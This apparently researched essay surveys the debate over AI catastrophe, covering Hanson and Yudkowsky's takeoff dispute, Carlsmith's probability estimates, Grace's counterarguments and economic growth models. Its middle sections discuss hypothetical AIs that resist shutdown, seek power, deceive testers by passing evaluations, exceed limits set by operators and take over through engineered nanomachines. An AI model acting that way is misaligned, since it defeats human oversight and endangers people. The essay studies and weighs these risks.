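# The case for AI catastrophe and economists' objections to it: growth, speed and the value of successors

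## Who disagrees about AI catastrophe, and about what?

Researchers, economists and philosophers disagree about whether artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. Their dispute concerns superintelligence, an AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Some writers think superintelligence will probably kill everyone, or permanently take power from people, unless somebody stops its development. People usually call these writers "doomers", sometimes as an insult and sometimes as a plain description.

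Many critics reply with arguments from economics: new technologies have taken decades to spread, slow tasks hold back fast ones, and rivals and courts restrain even very rich firms. An objection is economist-style if it rests on growth theory, incentives, markets or the history of technology, whether or not its author is an economist. Economists also disagree with each other. Robin Hanson, one of the doomers' longest-standing opponents, expects a larger jump in growth than most other economists would consider.

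AI had advanced a long way by the end of 2026. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that the length of software task the best systems could complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs, had been doubling every three to four months since 2024. In November, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Others have since verified the proof.

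### The debate of 2008

In November and December 2008 Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued about this on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later collected the posts in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013).

Yudkowsky claimed that a sufficiently skilled AI would be able to improve its own design, and that each improvement would help it make more until it was far ahead of everything else on Earth. He thought that, by default, its builders would not understand it well enough to give it the goals they wanted, and its goals would then be fixed for good. Hanson accepted that machine minds could transform the economy, but he denied that one small team could go quickly from obscurity to world domination, since progress usually comes from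 many small insights spread over many people.

Three terms in this debate are easy to confuse. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement in which each round of progress comes faster than the last. For example, it would be an explosion if the systems' first doubling in capability took twelve months, the second nine and the third just under seven. If the second took fifteen months and the third nineteen, the systems would still be improving themselves, but more slowly each time. Foom is an intelligence explosion inside a single project, in which that project overtakes the rest of the world within days or months.

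Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how fast a foom had to be. Summing up, Hanson took Yudkowsky to mean that one AI could go from unimportant to dominant in roughly a week. He estimated that this would require growth of over twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings at roughly one every three hours. Yudkowsky answered that this did not sound right. He pictured some years of work to reach a critical point, then a gain of two to six orders of magnitude that would bring the AI to nanotechnology, then further gains. The next day, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his positions, he added that his argument would still hold if a foom took two years. Hanson objected that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that a project could keep its security for two years, though with difficulty.

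Timing mattered less to the two men's disagreement than whether one project could get far ahead of all the others. Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be emulations, copies of human brains running on computers, but machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain copying. That counts against his picture of how AI would arrive. It does not settle whether one project could leave its competitors behind, because competing laboratories can share or copy advances in machine learning too.

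Hanson and Yudkowsky also forecast in different ways. Hanson relied mainly on the outside view, forecasting from the record of similar cases, which for him were the great accelerations of economic history, such as farming and industry. Yudkowsky relied mainly on the inside view, forecasting from how the case at hand works, and he reasoned about what a mind could do once it could rewrite itself. An inside view can leave out whatever its author failed to think of, and Hanson complained that anybody can pick two things that speed each other up, ignore diminishing returns, and predict infinite growth. The outside view depends on someone choosing which cases count as similar. Yudkowsky thought the right comparisons included the origin of life and the origin of human minds, but Hanson asked why anyone should accept them.

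Some economists were more skeptical than Hanson. When the book appeared, a writer on the economics site Econlib agreed with him that a superintelligence, if one came, would arrive gradually and from many places. But the writer was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all, and argued that observation teaches us more about the world than imagination does.

### How the quarrel continued

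Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. According to *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, the motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion "will quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world" than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did. Hanson opposed it and counted the debate as a win, but cautioned that the result probably reflected little on him, since contrarians usually win such debates.

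Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, then became the main advocate of gradual change, and he debated it with Yudkowsky around the end of 2021. Christiano made "gradual" testable by predicting that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even this slow version would be far outside modern experience. Christiano gave the fast version about a one in three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

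That essay also illustrates why a smooth curve might be little comfort. If an AI's effective IQ tripled every year, its rise from 5 to 15 would lead to a minor paper, while its rise from 66 to 200 would change everything in society. The rate of progress would be the same in both years, but people outside the field would notice only the second. Christiano answered that AI companies will be looking for useful abilities all along, so they will find and sell weaker versions first, and those will give the world warning.

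Hanson restated his position in 2023. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply from the doomer side, quotes his forecast that if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a transition "sometime in the next few centuries". The transition would last about a decade, after which the economy might double every few months or faster. Hanson was disappointed that so many people gave the catastrophe scenario a high probability when it was so far from past experience.

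In 2024 Hanson debated Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, and they disagreed mainly about which trend to extrapolate. Hanson tracked how quickly machines were replacing human workers, and concluded that human-level AI might take a century. Shapira tracked the range of problems AI could solve and how well it solved them, a trend he thought was accelerating. Hanson's measure has the advantage of recording work people pay for, but it may lag behind what AI can do, because an employer can take years to reorganise around a system that already works.

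In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, made the doomers' case to general readers in a book named for its thesis, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed.

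Two months later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a measurement that each side could use. After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, it estimated that the company's models had been improving on benchmarks at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from the same month, criticizes benchmarks in general, citing internal data from OpenAI and Google that suggest AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark trends imply. The two findings are compatible, since a model can improve twice as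 fast on well-specified tests and still struggle with messy work.

Williams, who counts himself a sceptic, thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that believers in imminent superintelligence are wrong about the speed and scale of change, not its direction.

### Four disputes that people run together

Whether AI will transform the economy and whether it will kill us are separate questions, because either outcome is conceivable without the other. The economy could double every month, multiplying output by 4,096 in a year, while the AIs doing the work trade, keep contracts, pay dividends to human shareholders and never take over. Alternatively, growth could stay at 2% a year, doubling output in 35 years, because regulators keep AI off the roads and out of hospitals, while one system in one data centre becomes able to overpower everybody and does so. The disagreement about AI catastrophe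 contains at least four disputes.

One disagreement is about growth. World output now doubles every 15 years by Hanson's figure and every 25 or so by the figure in the essay on Christiano, which means it grows by roughly 3% to 5% a year. Explosive growth is about ten times faster than that. Writers usually set the threshold at 30% a year, which doubles output in a little over two and a half years. Whether AI could cause explosive growth depends on how it affects total factor productivity, an economy's output per unit of labour and capital combined. It also depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, which can lag far behind its invention.

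The main economic reason for doubt is the weak link, or bottleneck, an essential production task that stays slow. Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and eight years to test on patients. If AI cuts the design work to a day, the drug still takes eight years. Economists describe such cases with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, the scarce input limits output however plentiful the other becomes. When it is well above 1, producers can use more of the plentiful input instead, so cheap AI labour raises output much more.

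A second dispute is about the speed of AI progress, and AI capability can grow faster than economic output. Yudkowsky has seriously said that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car, because the car needs government permission and the catastrophe doesn't. He adds that an AI with hostile plans would have reason to hide its capabilities. If he is right, Christiano's early warning might never show up in the growth figures. But his argument also makes ordinary growth weak evidence against a coming catastrophe, which leaves observers fewer ways to find out if his theory is wrong.

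Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagree about safety, or whether humans can live securely among AIs more capable than themselves. The central worry is misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. Hanson wrote in 2023 that a transition of about ten years leaves plenty of time to find such problems through the ordinary testing done on large computer systems. Yudkowsky had written in 2008 that testing is not enough to guarantee that an AI has acquired the values its makers meant to give it. Extra time helps only if tests can find the fault, so a slow transition would reassure Hanson much more than Yudkowsky.

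The last dispute is about values, so growth statistics are irrelevant to it. Successors are the beings, human or artificial, that hold most power and resources after us, and value drift is change in what a population values from one generation to the next. Hanson once imagined emulated people who are only mildly upset at dying when many recent copies of them live on, and said this did not seem terrible to him. Yudkowsky wanted an AI with values derived from what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, and a guarantee that those values would never drift. Hanson replied that many people would see trying to put such an AI in charge of the world as an act of war.

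| Dispute | Yudkowsky | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the economy | may look ordinary until the end | doubling every few months, after a transition |
| Speed of AI progress | sudden, inside one project | gradual, across many |
| Human safety among stronger AIs | fatal by default | testing can catch the problems |
| Worth of successors | a loss if human values are lost | changed values can be acceptable |

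Other economists combine the answers differently. Charles Jones, a growth theorist at Stanford, expects bottlenecks to slow the economic effects of AI but still takes the risk of extinction seriously. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, a Nobel laureate, has forecast only a small gain in productivity over ten years, so he disagrees with Hanson about growth more than many doomers do.

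## How does the argument for catastrophe work?

The doomers' argument doesn't depend on a growth forecast. It has five premises:

1. People can build superintelligence.
2. Training selects how an AI behaves, and does not install goals that its makers chose.
3. Most goals give an AI a reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
4. A much more capable system would win a conflict with humanity.
5. People could not correct the first failure.

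Much of the technical reasoning is in *AGI Ruin*, an essay that Yudkowsky wrote in 2022, three years before his book with Soares. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can handle about as wide a range of problems as a person can.) Yudkowsky would count it as a success to build a powerful AI with a less than even chance of killing over a billion people, and he thinks that developers are not on course to manage even that. He expects that researchers would solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

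### Building superintelligence

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report Joseph Carlsmith wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares brains with computers to argue that human thinking is nowhere near a hard limit. The human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. Its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while modern processors run at around two billion cycles a second. A firing and a cycle are different things, so the comparison doesn't mean that a computer could think ten million times faster than a person. But a computer can fill a warehouse, and its owner can copy whatever runs on it.

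Yudkowsky argues that an AI need not stall at human level when it has nothing left to learn from people. His example is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. After about a day, it had surpassed everything people had worked out about the game.

Go may be an unusually favourable case, because AlphaZero could easily play huge numbers of games and always find out who had won. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, asks how much room for improvement other tasks offer. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future.) Nobody can beat perfect play at noughts and crosses. Forks have little room for improvement, and chaos in the atmosphere may stop even a superintelligence from forecasting the weather much further ahead than people do.

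Grace still guesses that most of the tasks that matter leave plenty of room to do better than people. In a contest such as hacking or military strategy, an AI only needs to be better than its opponent, not vastly better than people. Her objection is therefore a better argument that a superintelligence could achieve less than that nobody will build one. The premise also doesn't require an intelligence explosion, because steady progress would lead to superintelligence too, only later.

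### What training selects

A modern AI consists of billions of numbers. To train it, developers have it produce an answer, then they score the answer and adjust the numbers slightly so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Nobody writes a goal into the system, and several different goals could lead to the same high-scoring answers.

Suppose a company trains an AI assistant by asking people to rate its replies. The assistant might come to aim at helping people or at getting high ratings. Both aims produce the same replies until the assistant finds a falsehood that the raters can't detect. Yudkowsky adds that human raters make systematic mistakes, so an AI that learned to predict their ratings perfectly would learn the mistakes too.

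His main evidence comes from evolution. Natural selection favoured our ancestors only for leaving descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception. According to *AGI Ruin*, this is the only known case in which repeated selection produced a general intelligence, and humans did not come to pursue what they were selected for. For most of human prehistory our behaviour served our genes quite well. That changed only when technology altered our surroundings faster than selection could respond.

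Yudkowsky argues that skills survive such a change better than goals do. When a system holds a false belief, its predictions fail and further training corrects the belief. But an unintended goal may happen to produce good behaviour in training, and then training does not correct it. He concludes that an AI facing new conditions would keep its abilities but might not keep behaving as its makers wanted.

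Grace thinks this underrates machine learning. She compares values to faces. A child who draws a face from memory may leave out the nose, and a person who writes down human values from memory may leave out something just as important. But image generators that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. An AI that learns from many examples of what people care about might similarly end up with values close to ours. Close might be good enough, since people's values differ from each other's.

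The weakness in the comparison is that nobody can yet inspect a system's goal the way anybody can look at a generated face and see what is wrong with it. Grace herself names the dangerous exception, a system that understands its situation and could have almost any goal, but pretends to have the intended one until somebody gives it more freedom.

Carlsmith raised a different doubt in an exchange with Soares. Developers can watch for unwanted goals and redesign the environment when they find one, which natural selection could not do. He gives some probability to AIs simply doing what people train them to do. Neither the single case of evolution nor I.J. Good-style reasoning about minds in general can rule that out, so this premise depends more on experiments than the others do.

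### Why most goals would make an AI seek power

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea of instrumental convergence: agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't do so if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire money, computing power and information, which help with nearly any task.

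An AI could kill people without hating them. In Yudkowsky's standard example, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible kills people because it can use their atoms. In Grace's gentler example, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but they become rivals if there isn't enough energy for both projects.

The obvious remedy is to build an AI that accepts correction and shutdown, a property researchers call corrigibility. Yudkowsky reports that he and his colleagues at MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent design for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to get itself shut down. He compares the task to teaching a system arithmetic while insisting that 222 plus 222 is 555. The exception might hold on the training problems, but he expects it to break on new ones.

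Researchers including Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares in 2015 and Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021 have tried to prove mathematically that agents tend to seek power. The philosopher David Thorstad raises five challenges to such theorems in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. If he is right, the premise has to rest on the informal reasoning about coffee and paperclips, which is persuasive about which way an AI's incentives point but doesn't show how strong they are.

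Grace questions how strong the incentive to take over would be. She would like some good romance, and ruling the universe might help, but it would be so difficult and take so many resources that she never considers it. The same may be true of most goals an AI has. To put numbers on her point, suppose an AI can get 90% of what it wants by working within the law, while a takeover attempt would get it everything if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. The attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is above 90%. If the AI could get just 10% of what it wants lawfully, the chance would only have to be above 10%.

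Proponents of the argument reply that the chance of success rises with capability, so takeover might make sense for a superintelligence even if it would be absurd for a person with the same goal. This reply depends on the next premise, because an AI that wanted only modest or short-term things would still have little to gain from takeover. Grace points out that someone who cares most about winning a timed game of chess shouldn't spend that time raising money for better lessons.

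She also doubts that companies will want AIs that pursue any goal so single-mindedly. An AI could make plans and forecasts like a person trying to make Walmart profitable, without ever considering manipulating everybody's brain with nanotechnology. Employers already tend to prefer staff who follow the rules over staff who advance the company in ways nobody foresaw. A reader replies in a comment under her essay that competition will favour the more ruthless design, since an AI that aims to be the best possible investor will make more money than one that imitates a human investor. Both pressures seem real. Buyers' preference for safer AIs is strongest when the harm falls on them, and Grace accepts that they will tolerate too much harm to others.

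### Who would win a conflict

In Yudkowsky's usual scenario, an AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes proteins to order, then pays or persuades somebody to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins assemble into a tiny factory, which builds machines that copy themselves, spread through the atmosphere and enter everyone's bloodstream. The machines then all strike at the same moment. He offers this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, and expects that a real one would find a more effective method.

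The scenario requires that thinking alone can solve most of the problem, and Soares argues that it can in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Living cells already build machinery out of proteins, so a mind that understood proteins well enough could use the same methods, and it could hire people over the internet for the physical work. He also thinks that more weak thinking can't replace less good thinking. For example, he says he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work from trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours from six-year-olds.

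Carlsmith replied that technologies usually work badly before they work well. The first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and it took years before one could cross the Atlantic. He also found it harder to describe how an AI could take over without nanotechnology, biotechnology or nearly unlimited hacking. Soares answered that a nearly finished design for a nanofactory might do many impressive things, but would not do 90% of the job of saving the world.

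Grace objects more generally that people owe most of their power to society and rather little to individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took around a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people of the century. An AI somewhat smarter than von Neumann would not have built the bomb alone.

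She adds that clever people don't generally rule the less clever. People with an IQ of 130 earn perhaps $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is useful but doesn't give them control over others. Power also depends on money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty, and an AI might have none of these.

These comparisons are strong against a single AI slightly above human level, but much weaker against millions of copies that think quickly and share what they learn, because such a population would be a society of its own. Grace accepts that AIs with the combined ability of a million modern civilisations probably could take over, and that AIs may be better than people at absorbing knowledge and coordinating. So the premise depends on how much AI labour there will be, how much of it people will control, and whether the AIs will work together.

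Grace also applies the whole argument to corporations, which pursue goals that differ from humanity's, can do things no individual can, and seek power. Yet few people expect Walmart to exterminate humanity. A proponent of the argument can answer that corporations consist of people, who would mostly refuse to help and who need food and air themselves. Grace thinks this may well be right, but that proponents then have to add the difference as a premise and defend it.

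Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein (2022) answered Grace point by point in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. They argue that existing work already deals with some of her objections, and that others no longer apply if the case for risk is stated slightly differently. They think current methods of alignment (giving AIs the goals their makers intend) are probably not good enough to prevent a catastrophe. But they don't discuss in detail how hard the remaining problems are, which is what Grace and Yudkowsky disagree about most.

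### Why there might be no second try

Engineers usually learn from failures. When a bridge collapses, they study the collapse and build better bridges. Yudkowsky says that most of the danger from AI arises because this method fails if the first serious mistake kills everyone. Developers can learn a lot from weaker systems, but what they learn has to work the first time they apply it to a system powerful enough to kill them.

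He also doesn't think that one careful developer could just wait. Because chips and knowledge spread, he expects five other projects to be able to destroy the world within about two years of the first. Someone would therefore have to use a safe AI to stop the others, for example by having it destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips AIs run on. He doesn't recommend this, but he thinks any AI able to do something so drastic would be dangerous if its makers had got its goals wrong.

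Carlsmith thinks a sequence of smaller failures is quite plausible. AIs might steal money or seize control of infrastructure, and people might stop them each time, recall the products and pass new laws. Nuclear accidents helped turn countries such as the United States away from nuclear power, and most countries have not pursued human cloning. He also objects to picturing deployment as a single, irreversible step. Companies release systems to a few users, watch what goes wrong and withdraw them if necessary, so they collect evidence throughout.

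Soares answered with the example of the coronavirus pandemic, which he described as a ten-trillion-dollar warning about biological risks. He predicted that governments would still not ban the research that makes viruses more dangerous. The benefits of that research are doubtful and only a handful of academics defend it, while AI has far richer defenders. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but he replied that governments would respond very differently if an AI had killed 50 million people and the world had barely stopped it. Soares agreed, but he doesn't expect that to happen, because he thinks few systems will be able to kill 50 million people without being able to kill everyone.

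Much therefore depends on how quickly capabilities rise through the dangerous range. If they rise slowly, Carlsmith's smaller disasters are likely to come first. But an AI with long-term goals might behave well for years because rebellion isn't yet worth the risk, in which case society would get no warnings to learn from.

### Carlsmith's six probabilities

In his report, Carlsmith turned a similar argument into a calculation. He gave a probability to each of six claims about what will happen by 2070, assuming the earlier ones are true. The claims concern AIs that make plans in pursuit of objectives, understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or hacking. Soares later gave his own quick figures for the same claims.

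| Claim | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such AIs at a feasible cost | 65% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 100% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 90% |
| Some of the AIs seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 95% |
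| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six together | about 5% | about 69% |

Carlsmith's figures for the six claims multiply to 5.1%, and he suggested adding a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the claims exactly. When he put in low and high values for each claim, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he said that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised that estimate to more than 10%. He left Open Philanthropy in 2025 to help design Claude's character at Anthropic, one of the companies whose products his report concerns.

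Soares's total is about thirteen times as large as Carlsmith's. Two of the claims together account for more than a fivefold difference: that safe AIs are much harder to build than unsafe ones, and that the damage grows until humans lose power altogether. The date of arrival matters much less. Someone who was certain that people could build advanced AIs by the date in question, but kept Carlsmith's other five figures, would get about 8%.

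Soares also objects to the method of multiplying probabilities. A person who wants to seem reasonable will hesitate to give any claim a probability close to 100%. If each claim gets about 50%, the combined probability is 12.5% for three claims and under 2% for six, whatever the subject. He and others at MIRI call this the multi-stage fallacy. The same method can also make survival look unlikely. Suppose humanity survives only if it has twenty years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers are competent and careful. If these conditions have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival comes out at 22.5%.

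He adds that people tend to forget how much they would learn if the early claims came true. If companies have built dangerous AIs that look safe, society's judgement has probably gone wrong more generally, so people should give the later claims much higher probabilities.

Carlsmith accepted some of this, and said he had considered revising his figures to link the trillion-dollar disaster more closely to total loss of power. But he thinks some predictions do require several separate things to happen, and that multiplying is then correct, as with the chance that someone wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark eats them. He also noted that Soares's three conditions for survival aren't all necessary, since a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem in fifteen years. His own shorter version, with three claims at 65%, 35% and 20%, still gives about 5%. That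 reduces the worry about the number of steps, though he chose those figures after settling on 5% and was trying to be consistent.

Both men's totals are estimates rather than measurements. The calculation is most useful for showing where they disagree, which is mostly over how hard it is to give an AI safe goals and how well society would respond to failures.

### Tests on current models

Developers can test whether their models behave as intended, but the results need careful reading. Suppose a new model doesn't reliably stay within the limits people have set on what it may do, so its developer decides not to release it.

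Such a model may have a goal its makers never intended, it may have misunderstood the limits, or its training may have rewarded finishing a task more strongly than respecting them. None of these explanations requires a lasting wish for power, but each means that training failed to produce the behaviour the developer wanted, which would give some support to Yudkowsky's second premise. The developer's decision would also give some support to Carlsmith, who expects ordinary testing to reveal many such faults before release and companies to have reasons not to release a model they can't trust.

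A good result is harder to interpret, because its value as evidence depends on how likely a dangerous model is to fail the test. Suppose a developer believes that a safe model would always pass and that a new model has a 50% chance of having dangerous goals. If a dangerous model would pass one time in five, a pass should lower the developer's estimate to about 17%. But if a dangerous model would detect the test and pass nine times in ten, a pass should lower the estimate only to about 47%.

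Yudkowsky expects capable AIs to be the second kind. *AGI Ruin* warns that an AI that understands its situation can choose its answers to mislead people, including about how clever it is. Carlsmith thinks such deception is possible but requires fairly specific conditions. The AI has to care about what happens after its release, expect to gain from deceiving people, and avoid being caught by those looking for deception. If AIs become good at deception gradually, developers should catch some clumsy attempts first.

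Developers can try to provoke the dangerous behaviour early by giving a weak model a fake opportunity to escape or to deceive its operators. Yudkowsky thinks this helps only if they foresee every problem that will appear later, produce it in the laboratory, and find a fix that still works on a much more capable system. He also warns against training a model until a detector stops finding bad thoughts in it. Such training may remove them, but it may also favour bad thoughts that the detector can't find.

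No current test can show what a superintelligence would do with a real opportunity to defeat humanity, since no current model has had one. Tests can show whether current methods produce the behaviour developers now intend, and whether failures become rarer or more common as models improve. If several generations of models became much more capable and also stayed more strictly within their limits, that would be evidence against Yudkowsky, but limited evidence, because he expects many of the worst problems to appear only at the end of that progress. He could agree with a developer that a current model poses little risk without changing his forecast.

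### The premises that economists attack

Economists mostly don't dispute the claims about training and power-seeking. Their theories often include agents who want more resources and whose interests differ from those of the people who hire them. To an economist, an AI with the wrong goals looks like an extreme case of a problem that firms and governments already manage with contracts, supervision and competition. Few economists deny that superintelligence is possible. Forecasts like Acemoglu's cover AI's effects over the next decade.

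Economists mainly dispute the claim that a more capable system would win. Soares thinks that designing nanomachines is limited only by thinking, while an economist who believes in weak links would expect slow experiments, scarce equipment and uncooperative people to delay an AI just as they delay a drug company. Carlsmith allows for such delays, since some kinds of science need laboratories, workers and physical trials. Hanson also rejects the claim that there is no second try, because he trusts ordinary testing. Unlike most of the others, he questions whether losing our place to successors would be so terrible.

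The economists' objections apply mostly to one step in Carlsmith's calculation, the 40% chance that a very costly failure would grow into a permanent loss of human power. If competition, law and physical bottlenecks reduced that chance to 10%, his original estimate of the risk of catastrophe would fall from about 5% to a little over 1%.

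## Is AI like electricity, or like the start of industry?

Economists who expect AI to change the world slowly usually compare it with electricity, cars and computers. Hanson compares it with the start of farming and industry. Both comparisons are outside views, but they lead to very different forecasts because growth in the richest countries has been steady for two centuries, while growth over the whole of human history has sped up enormously.

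### Two centuries of steady growth

Output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020). At that rate it doubles about every 41 years. *Secular bipolar growth rate of the real US GDP per capita* (2016) puts the trend slightly higher, at 1.9% to 2%. The paper calls it remarkable that growth stayed so close to this trend through two world wars, the collapse of the Bretton Woods currency system in 1973 and several financial crashes.

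Over the same period Americans acquired electric light, cars, computers and the internet, and none of these lifted growth far above the trend for long. Perhaps growth would have slowed without them, and each new technology made up for the fading contribution of an older one. If AI follows the same pattern, it could change nearly every job and still leave growth at about 2%.

In a paper written at Open Philanthropy, David Roodman describes the usual forecast that world growth should settle at 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing and poorer countries will grow less quickly as they catch up with the richest. But he thinks the theory behind this forecast has a gap, since standard models produce steady growth only because economists assume that something important, such as technology, improves at a fixed rate. Charles Jones has proposed that population growth is what ultimately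 keeps growth steady. Yet American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per head kept growing at much the same pace. Without a convincing explanation of why the trend has lasted, it is hard to say what would end it.

### Hanson's growth eras

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998, revised 2000) fits a curve to estimates of world output over the past two million years. It assumes that the economy passes through eras, each with its own fixed doubling time. The activity behind a new era starts out tiny but grows much faster than everything else, so it eventually makes up most of output. For example, if farm output were a thousand times larger than industrial output but doubled every 900 years, while industrial output doubled every 15, industry would overtake farming in about 150 years. The whole economy would then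 grow at industry's pace.

Hanson tried adding the eras' outputs, but preferred to combine outputs *x* and *y* as (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*). When *a* is 1, this is ordinary addition. Larger values make the economy switch to the faster era more suddenly, and values close to zero make the change very gradual. The best fit gave 2.4 for the start of farming and 0.094 for the start of industry. Hanson finds it plausible that industry began more gradually, because hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour, while better farming freed workers for industry.

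| Era | Doubling time, simple addition | Doubling time, Hanson's preferred fit |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Industry | 58 years from 1730, then 15 years from 1903 | 6.3 years |

In the preferred fit, the economy grew about 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. Hanson asked what would happen if the next era brought a similar speed-up. Dividing the industrial economy's doubling time of 6.3 years by those two ratios gives doubling times of 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Even at 2.3 weeks, output would grow more than six-million-fold in a year. In the abstract of the final version, Hanson claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era within a century, with a doubling time of days.

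He could say much less about when it would start. If each era lasts for about as many doublings as the one before, the next transition should come around 2067 or 2075. But when he counted the doublings slightly differently, he got 1976 and 1996, which had already passed.

Hanson also checked how well his method would have worked in 1900. With only the data up to that year, simple addition predicted that the world economy would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred formula predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it dated the full arrival of industry to 2060 instead of 2020, the date estimated from the complete data.

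The preferred fit also matches later growth poorly. It implies that world growth should be speeding up towards a doubling of output every 6.3 years. Hanson took the doubling time in 2000 to be about 15 years, but by Roodman's figures output then took 19 years to double.

### Roodman's curve

Roodman tested whether a single rule, without separate eras, could describe world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. His rule was that a larger economy grows faster. If *Y* is world output, its growth rate is roughly *s* × *Y*^*B*, where *s* and *B* are constants. He added a term for depreciation and another for random shocks, such as plagues. If *B* were zero, growth would be steady. Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55, which means that the growth rate rises by about 46% each time output doubles.

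A curve like this reaches infinity on a definite date. If one doubling took ten years, the next would take just under seven and the one after that a little under five. Infinitely many doublings would fit into about 32 years.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), a plainer account of the same work, gives 2047 as the median year in which output becomes infinite, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, an essay by one of his colleagues, the model also implies a 50% chance of explosive growth (30% a year or more) by 2043.

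Roodman gives a simple example of how growth can lead to faster growth. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and it produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to four. The economy can now add four units to each input instead of one. Each input triples, from two units to six, and output rises ninefold, to 36. Growth speeds up because everybody can use the same technology at once, unlike a machine, which only one factory can use at a time.

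Because infinite output is impossible, Roodman thinks the date the model gives for it shows that something missing from the model must start to matter before then, such as limits on energy or the time new ideas take to spread. When he added natural resources that production uses up, output in the model shot upwards and then collapsed. He concludes that the economy's long-run path is unstable, and that an explosion driven by AI and a collapse are both possible.

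Curves of this kind have failed before. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to one to two thousand years of world population data and calculated, evidently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

### Few cases and poor data

Hanson's long record contains only two transitions between human economies. He adds a third by treating the growth of animal brains as an earlier era, in which the largest brains doubled in size every 34 million years, but he concedes that this isn't obviously economic growth. Two or three cases are very little evidence for predicting the size of another jump.

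Roodman's equation draws on every point in the record, but it fits some of the most important ones badly. When he fitted it to the data up to 1700 and ran many simulations forward, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of them, so the equation doesn't account for the Industrial Revolution. Since 1990, output has been lower than the equation predicts. For income per head, the fit is so poor that the median simulation explodes by 6600 BC.

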